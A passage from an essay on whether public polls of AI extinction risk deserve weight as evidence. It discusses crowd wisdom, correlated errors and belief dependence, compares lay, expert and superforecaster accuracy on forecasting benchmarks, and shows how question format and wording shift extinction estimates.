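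Public fear can raise a forecaster's estimate if she treats it as evidence of danger, and lower it if she expects it to create political pressure that reduces the risk. Which effect is larger depends on the forecaster, but it seems quite possible that the second is. Fear might also increase the risk, for instance by driving AI development into secrecy. Whether she expects the public's reaction to lower or raise the risk, the forecaster is using the answers as facts about people, so respondents don't need to know anything about machine learning. They can probably report their own reactions better than experts can, though not perfectly, since someone who tells a pollster that she wants strict rules may still vote on the price of food.

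This also makes it hard to score anyone's estimate, including the public's. If citizens put the risk at 15%, and their alarm leads to laws that cut it to 3%, their estimate may have been right for a world without those laws. Experts who had assumed a complacent public should change their estimates when they see the poll, even though they have learned nothing new about the technology.

### The case for crowds

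People who treat public estimates as evidence can point to cases where crowds guessed accurately. The most famous comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and analysed the other 787. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found errors in both numbers. The middle guess was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197, which was exactly the mean of all the guesses. Half of the competitors were still wrong by 35 pounds or more.

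Galton thought this reflected well on democratic judgement, since the average competitor was probably about as fit to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the crowd consisted of experts. Galton answered that nearly 800 people were too many to be mostly experts, that some guesses were wild, and that people who know little about horses still bet on races. But he admitted he had no facts to test this, and suggested that future cards ask for the competitor's occupation.

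Even if Galton was right about who took part, the contest was about as favourable to a crowd as a contest can be. Competitors guessed the weight of an ox on show. Some were butchers and farmers, who would have learned from the scales how good their earlier guesses were. The fee discouraged jokes, the prize rewarded care, and no one had campaigned to sway the guesses. A respondent to a poll on AI extinction pays no fee, can win no prize for accuracy, and has probably heard quite a few people argue about the answer. She has also had no feedback, because no one has ever been able to check an estimate of this kind against the outcome.

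Errors about a rare event are also lopsided. Guesses at an ox's weight can easily be too high or too low, so the errors may cancel. But if the true probability of extinction is 2%, a respondent can be at most 2 points too low and up to 98 points too high. If one respondent in ten answers 50% for reasons unrelated to AI, the mean will be at least 5% even if everyone else answers zero. A median avoids this problem, but not the others.

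The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theoretical defence of majority judgement in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. If the voters are all equally likely to be right, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right grows with the size of the group and approaches certainty. For instance, if each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time in a group of 101 and more than 99.9% of the time in a group of 1,001.

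But the theorem also implies that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. For AI extinction, there are no past answers to show whether lay people are right more often than not. A later section covers the accuracy of lay forecasters on other questions.

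It also isn't obvious what being "right" would mean here. If the majority answers that AI will not destroy humanity, they will probably turn out to be right whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%. Someone who knows nothing can be right about almost every rare catastrophe by always predicting that it won't happen. A government needs to know whether the risk is nearer to 10% or 0.1%, and it can't learn that from a correct majority on the yes-or-no question.

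Even a useful warning can leave a rare event unlikely. Suppose most people would fear a technology in 90% of cases where it is deadly and 30% of cases where it is harmless. Widespread fear would then be decent evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 3. But if only one technology in a hundred is deadly, that fear would raise the probability from 1% to about 3%.

The other well-known result is about averages. Scott Page, a social scientist, calls it the diversity prediction theorem. Take the squared error of each person's estimate and average these errors. Then subtract the diversity of the crowd, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. The result is always the squared error of the mean:

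(*c* − *t*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *t*)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *c*)²,

where *t* is the true value, *x*ᵢ are the individual estimates and *c* is their mean.

Suppose that the right probability for extinction is 2%, and that three respondents answer 1%, 20% and 60%. Their mean is 27%. In squared percentage points, their individual errors average about 1,230, their diversity is about 605, and the error of the mean is 625. The mean's error is about half the average individual error, but it is much larger than that of an expert who says 5%, whose squared error is 9. Page's theorem compares the crowd only with its own members, so it doesn't show whether the crowd is more accurate than an expert.

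The diversity prediction theorem holds for any set of numbers, so it needs no assumption about competence or independence. For the same reason, it can't show that a crowd is accurate. If a frightening film raises each of the three answers by ten points, the diversity stays at 605 while the squared error of the mean nearly doubles, to 1,225.

### Errors that people share

The film in this example causes a *correlated error*, an error that many respondents share, so averaging does not cancel it. One can model each respondent's error as the sum of a shared part, with variance *S*, and a personal part, with variance *T*, where the personal parts are independent of each other and of the shared part. Averaging *n* respondents leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the personal part by *n*, so the variance of the average error is *S* + *T*/*n*.

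The correlation *r* between any two people's errors is *S*/(*S* + *T*). In terms of *r*, the variance of the average error is (*S* + *T*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* fully independent respondents would have a variance of (*S* + *T*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is the number of independent respondents that the *n* correlated ones are worth. With 1,000 respondents and a correlation of 0.3, *m* is about 3.3. Polling 10,000 people would not noticeably improve on this, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*. Even a correlation of 0.01, which sounds negligible, reduces 1,000 respondents to 91.

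The formula is still somewhat favorable to polls, because it assumes that the shared error is as likely to be upward as downward. If everyone's answer is ten points too high, the mean of a million answers is also ten points too high.

Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI extinction, and a poll can't reveal it. The personal part of respondents' error shows up in the spread of their answers, but the shared part shifts all the answers together and can't be detected from the data. Wide disagreement therefore doesn't show that respondents are independent. Answers in the *Politico* poll ranged from "almost certain" to little or no risk, which is compatible with all of them being too high, or too low, by a wide margin.

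Collecting answers privately does not make people's errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but voters still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, which usually makes their errors correlated. Public opinion on AI has many such common causes. Most of the Reuters/Ipsos sample had followed the same news about a slowdown, and presumably many had seen *The Terminator*.

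Voters' judgments may well be independent once we take as given the causes they share, such as what the newspapers reported. But Condorcet's theorem would then require voters to be right more often than not whatever the newspapers reported, even when the reports were misleading, and that is hard to believe. The entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

Suppose the news about AI has a 70% chance of being sound, in which case each person is right 65% of the time, and a 30% chance of being misleading, in which case each is right 35% of the time. The average person is then right 56% of the time. If 101 such people were independent, their majority would be right about 89% of the time. But they all depend on the same news, so their majority is right only about 70% of the time, almost exactly when the news is sound. The same is true of a majority of a million people.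 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly rejects the claim that huge groups become infallible, but defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

### Whether dependent believers add anything

The formula treats dependence as a matter of degree, but philosophers have mostly argued about the extreme case, whether an opinion taken entirely from someone else counts at all. In one of Kelly's examples, you and nine others work on the same calculation. If the other nine all arrive at an answer different from yours, you should usually give yours up, even if you are the best of the ten. But if only one of the nine did the calculation and the rest copied, "the numbers drop out" and you are disagreeing with only one person.

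Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks this question about a novice who has to choose between rival experts. He argues that an additional believer adds support only if she is more likely to agree with the first believer when he is right than when he is wrong. A guru's thousand followers, who would accept whatever he told them, therefore add no support beyond the guru's own opinion. This is the likelihood-ratio test applied to a follower instead of a poll.

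Jennifer Lackey challenged this consensus in 2013. According to Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, her argument depends on how the second person relies on the first. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he checked it first, his agreement is worth something, because a checked answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. If he only satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, his agreement is still evidence that she is. If he copied blindly, he is irrational and not Beth's equal as a thinker, which is reason enough to ignore him. Lackey argues that none of these cases requires a principle that dependent opinions don't count.

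Barnett thinks we do need one, and his counterexample is persuasive. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people judge it by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn concludes that a certain chicken is female, and the millions conclude that it is male. They are as rational as Dawn, and none of them copied anyone. It would still be absurd to be almost certain that the chicken is male, because the millions all used the same method and their judgments therefore count as one.

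On his account, the value of a second opinion depends on whether we could have predicted it from the first. If we could be certain in advance that two people would agree, their agreement is worth no more than one opinion. If they are right or wrong independently of each other, and each is right five times in six, an answer they agree on is about 96% probable, against 83% for an answer from either alone. Lackey's cases fit this account well enough. Chad's checking matters because he might have found a mistake.

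Barnett gives another example that bears more directly on averaging. Anna and Beth are each right 90% of the time. Chad tosses a coin and copies one of them, so he is also right 90% of the time, but his opinion adds nothing for anyone who already knows Anna's and Beth's. Many members of the public may be in Chad's position, adopting the view of an expert they heard on the news, perhaps whichever one the programme happened to invite. Such people could have good forecasting records, but adding their estimates to the experts' only counts some experts again, with more weight on those who get more airtime.

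Barnett applies his account to opinions rather than people, so the same person can add evidence on one occasion and none on another. A respondent who says 10% because newspapers have just quoted Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate adds practically nothing. If she says 10% because she has watched her employer hand decisions to software that no one checks, she adds a little, since Hubinger probably doesn't know her employer.

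Dependence can even make agreement more valuable. If two reliable people tend to make mistakes in different places, they rarely agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement deserves more trust than that of two independent people. This argument applies to the *Politico* poll, in which Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to give the most alarmed answer, only if both groups are reliable and tend to err in different ways. They might err differently because they trust different politicians and news channels, but a story as big as the September warnings reaches both.

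### Looking for an informed minority

Most of these difficulties concern what the majority or the average knows. A few respondents may know much more. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method for finding out what those respondents think without knowing who they are. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how other people will answer it. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

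Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to say yes too. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to say yes. Suppose 65% answer yes, but people predicted on average that 75% would. "No" has 35% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so the method selects it even though most people answered yes.

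The reasoning applies beyond this example. Suppose respondents know that roughly 90% would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and roughly 65% if it weren't. Nobody is quite sure which is the case, so their predictions lie between 65% and 90%. The actual vote lies at one end of that range, so the true answer gets more votes than people predicted.

A pollster could easily do this for AI by asking respondents whether the risk of extinction is above 10% and what share of Americans will say it is. If 50% say yes but respondents predict 35% on average, then "yes" is surprisingly popular. None of the polls in the first section included a prediction question like this with its extinction question.

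However, the result may not be very informative. The method assumes that respondents have some idea of how opinion would look if AI were dangerous and how it would look if it weren't. People have this for state capitals because they know what mistakes others make in geography, but for AI they may know only what a recent poll found. Also, if fear of AI has grown quickly and people's impressions of one another's views lag behind, fear will be surprisingly popular whether or not it is justified. Prelec and his colleagues tested their method on questions whose answers could be checked, which isn't possible for this one.

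### The best case for a small positive weight

Most of the argument so far counts against lay estimates, but it doesn't justify giving them zero weight. Experts also have errors in common, and these give the public its best chance of being useful.

Some errors in expert estimates may come from selection. People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to take up research on AI safety, and people who think this is nonsense are more likely to build AI systems without worrying, so the average expert estimate depends on which of them a survey reaches. Other errors may come from financial interests. An employee with shares in an AI company has a reason to play down dangers that could bring in regulators, but he might also have a reason to exaggerate them, since a technology that could end humanity sounds like a powerful product. Surveying more experts doesn't remove an error they share.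 Most members of the public haven't chosen a career in AI and don't own a stake in an AI company, but they have interests too. Someone afraid of losing his job to AI may be inclined to believe the worst of it.

An expert also can't dismiss the public merely because she finds its estimate absurd. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a condition from David Christensen, on which one should explain a disagreement without relying on one's own reasoning about the disputed question. The condition has limits. In a case of Lackey's that they also report, a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4, and the denial mainly shows that something is wrong with the colleague. But the answer on AI risk is much less obvious, so an expert who wants to discount the public should appeal to something other than her own reasoning about the risk, such as the public's lack of relevant knowledge or its dependence on the news, though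 both are only partial.

How much weight could this justify? Suppose, to be as generous as possible to averaging, that the expert figure and the lay figure are two noisy readings of one quantity, like guesses at the ox, and that neither is too high or too low on average. Let the typical error, measured by the standard deviation, be *a* for the expert figure and *b* for the lay figure, and let *q* be the correlation between the two errors. The weight on the lay figure that makes the expected squared error smallest is

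(*a*² − *qab*) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2*qab*).

The best weight on the lay estimate is positive only if *q* is smaller than *a*/*b*. If the lay error is three times the expert error and the two are uncorrelated, the best weight is 10%. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about 4.5%. At a correlation of one third it is zero, and beyond that it is negative, so the analyst should move away from the public's figure. If the public simply repeats the experts' figure with some noise added, the formula gives exactly zero, as we would expect from Barnett's coin-tossing Chad.

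For the invented estimates of 5% and 15% in the previous section, a weight of 10% gives an average of 6%, and a weight of 4.5% gives about 5.5%. Even with uncorrelated errors, including the public reduces the typical error by only about 5%. Magnus (2011), in *The epistemology of inclusiveness (or) Particular epistemic communities are always a mess*, notes that involving more people can also make a group less reliable if they are biased or try to game the system, as respondents do when they tick the top box to send a message.

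It might be better to ask the public about fewer things. Lay people are at less of a disadvantage in predicting what society will do than in answering technical questions, so an analyst could apply the formula to each part of the question separately. The lay weight would then be close to zero for how AI systems will behave, but it could be much higher for whether workers will bother to check what an AI system has done. The equal weights that produced the average of 10% would be justified only if the public's error on the whole question were as small as the experts', and very little about how people form their views on AI suggests that it is.

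## How accurate lay forecasters have been

How much weight a lay estimate deserves depends on how large lay errors are compared with those of experts. Nobody can measure this for extinction, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, has compared the public with other forecasters on questions whose answers are now known.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test of how well language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, predict events. Software collects its questions from two kinds of source. Market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's probability. Dataset questions are templates that the software fills in from regularly updated statistics, such as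 the number of riots in the Philippines. All the questions concern the future, so the answers cannot have been in any model's training data.

For a human comparison, the researchers recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a paid-study website. In a one-hour survey, each person gave probabilities and reasons for 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. About 49 people answered each question, and the researchers scored the median answer. They also recruited 39 superforecasters, who had nine days to answer their 20 questions and could read and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through.

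The measure is the *Brier score*, which is the squared-error penalty from Pettigrew's argument about accuracy. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and if it doesn't happen she scores 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. These were the first results:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
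| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The public forecast reasonably well. Its median closed about 52% of the accuracy gap between always answering 50% and perfect foresight, compared with 62% for the superforecasters, and it was more accurate than the superforecasters on 22% of the questions. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but some of it may be because the superforecasters had nine days to forecast and the public had an hour. The public also matched the best model, even though that model was given the market's forecast.

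In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the public's median had dropped from second place to 22nd because newer models had overtaken it. The public's answers were the same ones as before. Superforecasters still led with 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. These scores adjust for the difficulty of the questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The adjustment matters a lot because GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. GPT-4.5 did well on market questions largely by copying the market forecasts in its instructions.

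By July 2026 the models had also apparently matched the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, and one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the group's score by 2028.

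Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the models are being compared with a "frozen human baseline" from 2024. The company has an obvious interest, but the objection is fair. The institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. Other evidence also supports caution. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or machine, had reliably beaten the market price. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led individual bots on a separate benchmark.

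These results don't strengthen the case for treating public estimates as evidence, since the public's median forecast was already less accurate than the superforecasters' in 2024. Someone who wants a second opinion on next month's events would now get a more accurate forecast from a good AI model than from a poll. Few people think this accuracy entitles the model to a say in policy, and the public doesn't lose its say by being less accurate.

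### The tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the answers to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis of the 38 questions that had resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on accuracy, at about the third percentile. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not significant.

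Lay people seem to trail by more in the tournament than on ForecastBench, but the tournament result compares individuals, whereas ForecastBench scored the median of about 49 lay answers. Taking the median of the tournament participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The same improvement for lay people would close more than half of the gap, but they might gain less, since their errors may be more correlated.

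Both groups the institute reports on, superforecasters and experts, underestimated AI progress. On four resolved questions about AI's results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For a gold medal at the Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The experts therefore did better on AI than their overall tie with the superforecasters suggests, so general accuracy scores are a poor basis for weighting the two groups' forecasts on AI. But both groups expected faster progress in green technology than occurred.

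Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions asked about improbable events, which didn't happen.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts about AI every month since June 2025. The panel has 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

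LEAP's public sample consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates or too few young people, but not for differences between people who volunteer for long forecasting surveys and people who don't. The participants are probably better informed than the respondents in the *Politico* poll, so LEAP may understate how far ordinary opinion is from expert opinion.

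The institute reports a separate median for each group. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) likewise compares five groups, including the public. Weighting all of LEAP's panelists equally would give the public nearly four-fifths of the total weight and hide most of what the survey found.

The table shows some of the differences. The first row comes from 2025. The second, third and last rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May. The fourth comes from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey from May and June.

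| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Probability by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 35% | 62% | 70% |
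| Share who expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The public mostly expects slower progress than the experts do, though on driverless cars the superforecasters expect the least progress. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's lower forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that lay panelists who had forecast accurately in other studies did not systematically expect more or less progress than those who had not.

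Most LEAP questions have yet to resolve, but one of the public's forecasts has already been exceeded. The lengths in the third row are the time a human expert would need for the task, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, above the public's median for the end of the year. If the year's final figure is above 3.2 hours, the experts' median will have been closer than the public's. The experts' median may also prove too low, since the May result was close to it with more than seven months of the year left.

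The public has also been slow to revise its forecasts. In 2025 and 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rating rose by 0.39 levels, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07.

### Slower progress, similar extinction risk

The public expects less AI progress and fewer AI disasters than experts do. Yet when researchers have asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, the public's typical answer has been about as high as the experts'. This looks odd if faster progress means more danger.

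The two answers are compatible, since someone can expect powerful AI to arrive late and to be very dangerous when it does. The public's gloomier view of AI's overall effect fits this. Expecting slower progress also need not lower the estimated risk by much. In the survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 2% probability to an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose, ignoring intermediate scenarios, that experts give rapid progress a 25% chance and the public gives it 10%. The experts' overall risk estimate is then 4%. If the public agreed with them about how dangerous each scenario is, its estimate would be 2.8%.

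These weights are invented because LEAP's own figures for its scenarios aren't probabilities. The question asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario is. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed out the difference.

The forecasts of major harm are harder to reconcile with the extinction estimates. Extinction by AI before 2050 would also count as an event that kills at least 50 people, so the 35% and the 62% include the probability of extinction. If both groups put extinction by 2050 at, say, 2%, the public would be giving extinction about a 1 in 18 chance if a major AI disaster happens, and the experts 1 in 31. The public would then consider such a disaster less likely than the experts do, but nearly twice as likely to end in extinction. People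 could believe this, but it seems more likely that the two questions bring different things to mind. The panelists who explained their forecasts of major harm mostly had in mind faults in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, whereas a question about extinction may make people think of *The Terminator*.

However, coherence is a requirement on one person's beliefs, and these figures are medians, some from different samples. A better test would ask the same people both questions and check whether those who expect the fastest progress also give the highest risk estimates. If they don't, an analyst could learn very little about a lay respondent's extinction estimate from her record of forecasting AI benchmarks.

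### From short questions to an unprecedented event

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015 identified people who forecast much better than others, but it treats extending such methods to long-range questions as an open problem. In Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting experiment from 2021 to 2023, both superforecasters and machine learning researchers underestimated even near-term progress on AI benchmarks, and by the second year only the researchers had improved.

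The tournament on existential risk offered a more direct test, because the same people answered short-run and long-run questions. Their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks. Neither sceptics nor pessimists can therefore cite the tournament to show that good forecasters share their view. But the finding covers the 169 participants, not the lay sample, which scored far lower.

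One problem is that the Brier score barely reflects differences between small probabilities. If the true probability of a disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 2%, she is wrong by a factor of 20, but this worsens her score by only about 0.0004 on average. The public trailed the superforecasters on ForecastBench by 0.025, about 70 times as much. So a forecaster can do very well on ordinary questions without being able to tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 2%, which is the skill that matters here. The no-change algorithm, which did so well in the tournament, would put the risk of extinction at zero and would score perfectly in every year before an extinction.

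This weakens the case against lay estimates that rests on track records, but gives no positive reason to trust them. Experts at least did better than superforecasters on AI, and superforecasters have a long record on geopolitics. Wherever all three groups have been scored, the public has done worse than at least one of the others. The public's agreement with experts about extinction is weak evidence for its estimates, because the experts disagree among themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a group of experts worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe from it by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. These figures differ by a factor of more than 160, so almost any lay estimate will look reasonable beside them.

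## What extinction polls measure: answer scales, wording and attention

Changing how a question is asked can move lay estimates of extinction risk by far more than the gap between worried and sceptical forecasters. In one experiment, it lowered the estimates by a factor of more than half a million, although respondents were given no argument.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates recruited on Prolific, most of them British or American. They answered in percentages, giving a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%). Rodriguez and Harris (2024) report in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts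 think about existential risks* that Karger, the institute's research director, at first wondered whether he could have skipped the superforecasters and experts and asked random people on the internet.

The institute then went back to the same pool of people and showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a tossed coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked respondents to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction this century. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, which is lower than the newborn's chance of becoming president, and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

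The lay estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2% when given as a percentage and 1 in 30 million when given as odds, a 600,000-fold difference. With 8 billion people alive, the first amounts to 160 million expected deaths and the second to about 270. Anyone who averages lay estimates with other people's will get a very different result depending on which one they use.

The tiny figures people gave after seeing the examples are also hard to believe, so the examples may not have taught them what small probabilities mean. Karger's team had hoped the examples would help, because people who name a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If the yearly risk never changed, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 would give humanity a life expectancy of more than a billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million. The figures are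 also inconsistent with another of the graduates' answers. Their median year for human extinction was 2500, according to Williams, who wrote up the tournament's questions about humanity's future with the institute. A constant yearly risk that gives a 50% chance of extinction by 2500 gives about an 11% chance by 2100, which is roughly twice the graduates' 5% and more than a million times their 1 in 15 million.

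The institute switched the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the drop. It also asked people the same question again, and some may have taken this as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

The answer scale could matter a lot. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but hardly worth discussing may well write 1 or 2 on a percentage scale, since those are the smallest whole numbers above zero. Asked for odds, the same person may say one in a million, because people mostly hear odds in connection with lotteries and lightning. Even people who work with risk can pick a number that doesn't match their words. Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

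The examples seem to matter too, though perhaps not because people learn from them. In later work the institute removed the least probable events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks they may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, the number they gave depended on which examples the researcher had listed.

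*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments in which people estimated the likelihood of improbable hazards more ordinary than extinction. They answered on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", with or without comparison risks, shown either as a set or on a risk ladder, which ranks them by probability. The scale strongly affected people's estimates, and seeing comparisons did not reduce this effect. Nor did comparisons bring people's numbers closer into line with the ratings they gave on other scales. They did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but changed estimates of more common ones less.

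Adding examples to a percentage question would probably lower extinction estimates somewhat, and changing the scale could move them again. Researchers can check estimates of lightning deaths against official records, but they have no such records for extinction by AI. A lower estimate is more accurate only if the risk really is tiny, which is disputed.

A better experiment would include experts and divide respondents into four groups, one for each combination of answer format (percentages or odds) and examples (with or without). Rodriguez and Harris report that by September 2024 the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. It had started a larger study, led by Pavel Atanasov, of how people forecast events of low and middling probability. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others. The study could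 show how best to ask about lightning and bee stings, but applying its results to extinction would still require assuming that people misjudge extinction in the same way.

### Numbers that aren't probabilities

A respondent who writes a percentage may not have a probability in mind. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin studied surveys in which people could write in any probability, and found suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. They argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many of these people were thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty" and meant that they didn't know. When respondents saw an explicit scale from 0 to 100%, fewer of them answered 50.

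The public's estimate of AI extinction risk depends on which statistic is quoted. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023) analyses a survey in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%, while 13% of people gave exactly zero. Jamie E and Moss recommend showing the whole distribution rather than a single figure, and warn that the answers could depend heavily on how the question is asked.

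If, for example, a fifth of these respondents wrote 50% to mean that they had no idea, they would account for 10 of the 26 points in the mean, and everyone else would average 20%. Leaving them out would also lower the median, because their answers are all above it.

Rethink Priorities' median of 15% is more than seven times the college graduates' 2%, although both groups came from Prolific and gave percentages for the same event by the same date. The graduates answered in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Rethink Priorities adjusted its results to match the whole adult population. Its short survey also presented the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which may have made that risk seem more serious. In an earlier survey, in April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) offered 2,444 adults verbal answers instead of percentages,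 and only 22% called extinction by AI within 50 years at least moderately likely.

Some answers are jokes or random clicks. In YouGov's August 2025 survey on the most likely causes of human extinction, 3% of Americans chose a zombie apocalypse, including 6% of those under 30, and 2% chose an alien invasion. These figures roughly indicate how many respondents weren't serious, and they are well below the 16% who chose AI. A few insincere answers barely affect a ranking, but if 3% of respondents give a probability of 100% as a joke, they add three points to the public's average, which is about the whole probability the tournament's experts gave to AI extinction.

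Rethink Priorities included two attention checks, and its exclusions cut the sample from 2,503 to 2,407. Such checks catch people who don't read the questions, but not someone who reads carefully and then writes 100% to annoy the pollster or send a message.

### Choosing a cause and thinking of one

Pollsters can ask people which dangers they consider most likely to end humanity instead of asking for a number. YouGov has asked the British public this for years, letting them pick up to three causes from a list. In 2016, 5% picked robots or artificial intelligence, and in February 2022 only 7% did. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported 17%, after the release of ChatGPT and warnings from AI researchers.

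A list may lead people to choose causes they would not have thought of themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to type in the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. Only 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change, which 38% had picked from YouGov's list. Rethink Priorities points out that its respondents nearly always filled in all three spaces, while YouGov's picked about two causes each. This should have raised the share for every cause, but AI's share was still lower than in YouGov's poll.

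Rethink Priorities offers two possible explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone suggests it, but then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but not mention it because it sounds silly, until seeing it on a list reassures them that it is a respectable answer. The open question is the better guide to what was on people's minds if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, it understates how many people believe in the danger and the list is more accurate.

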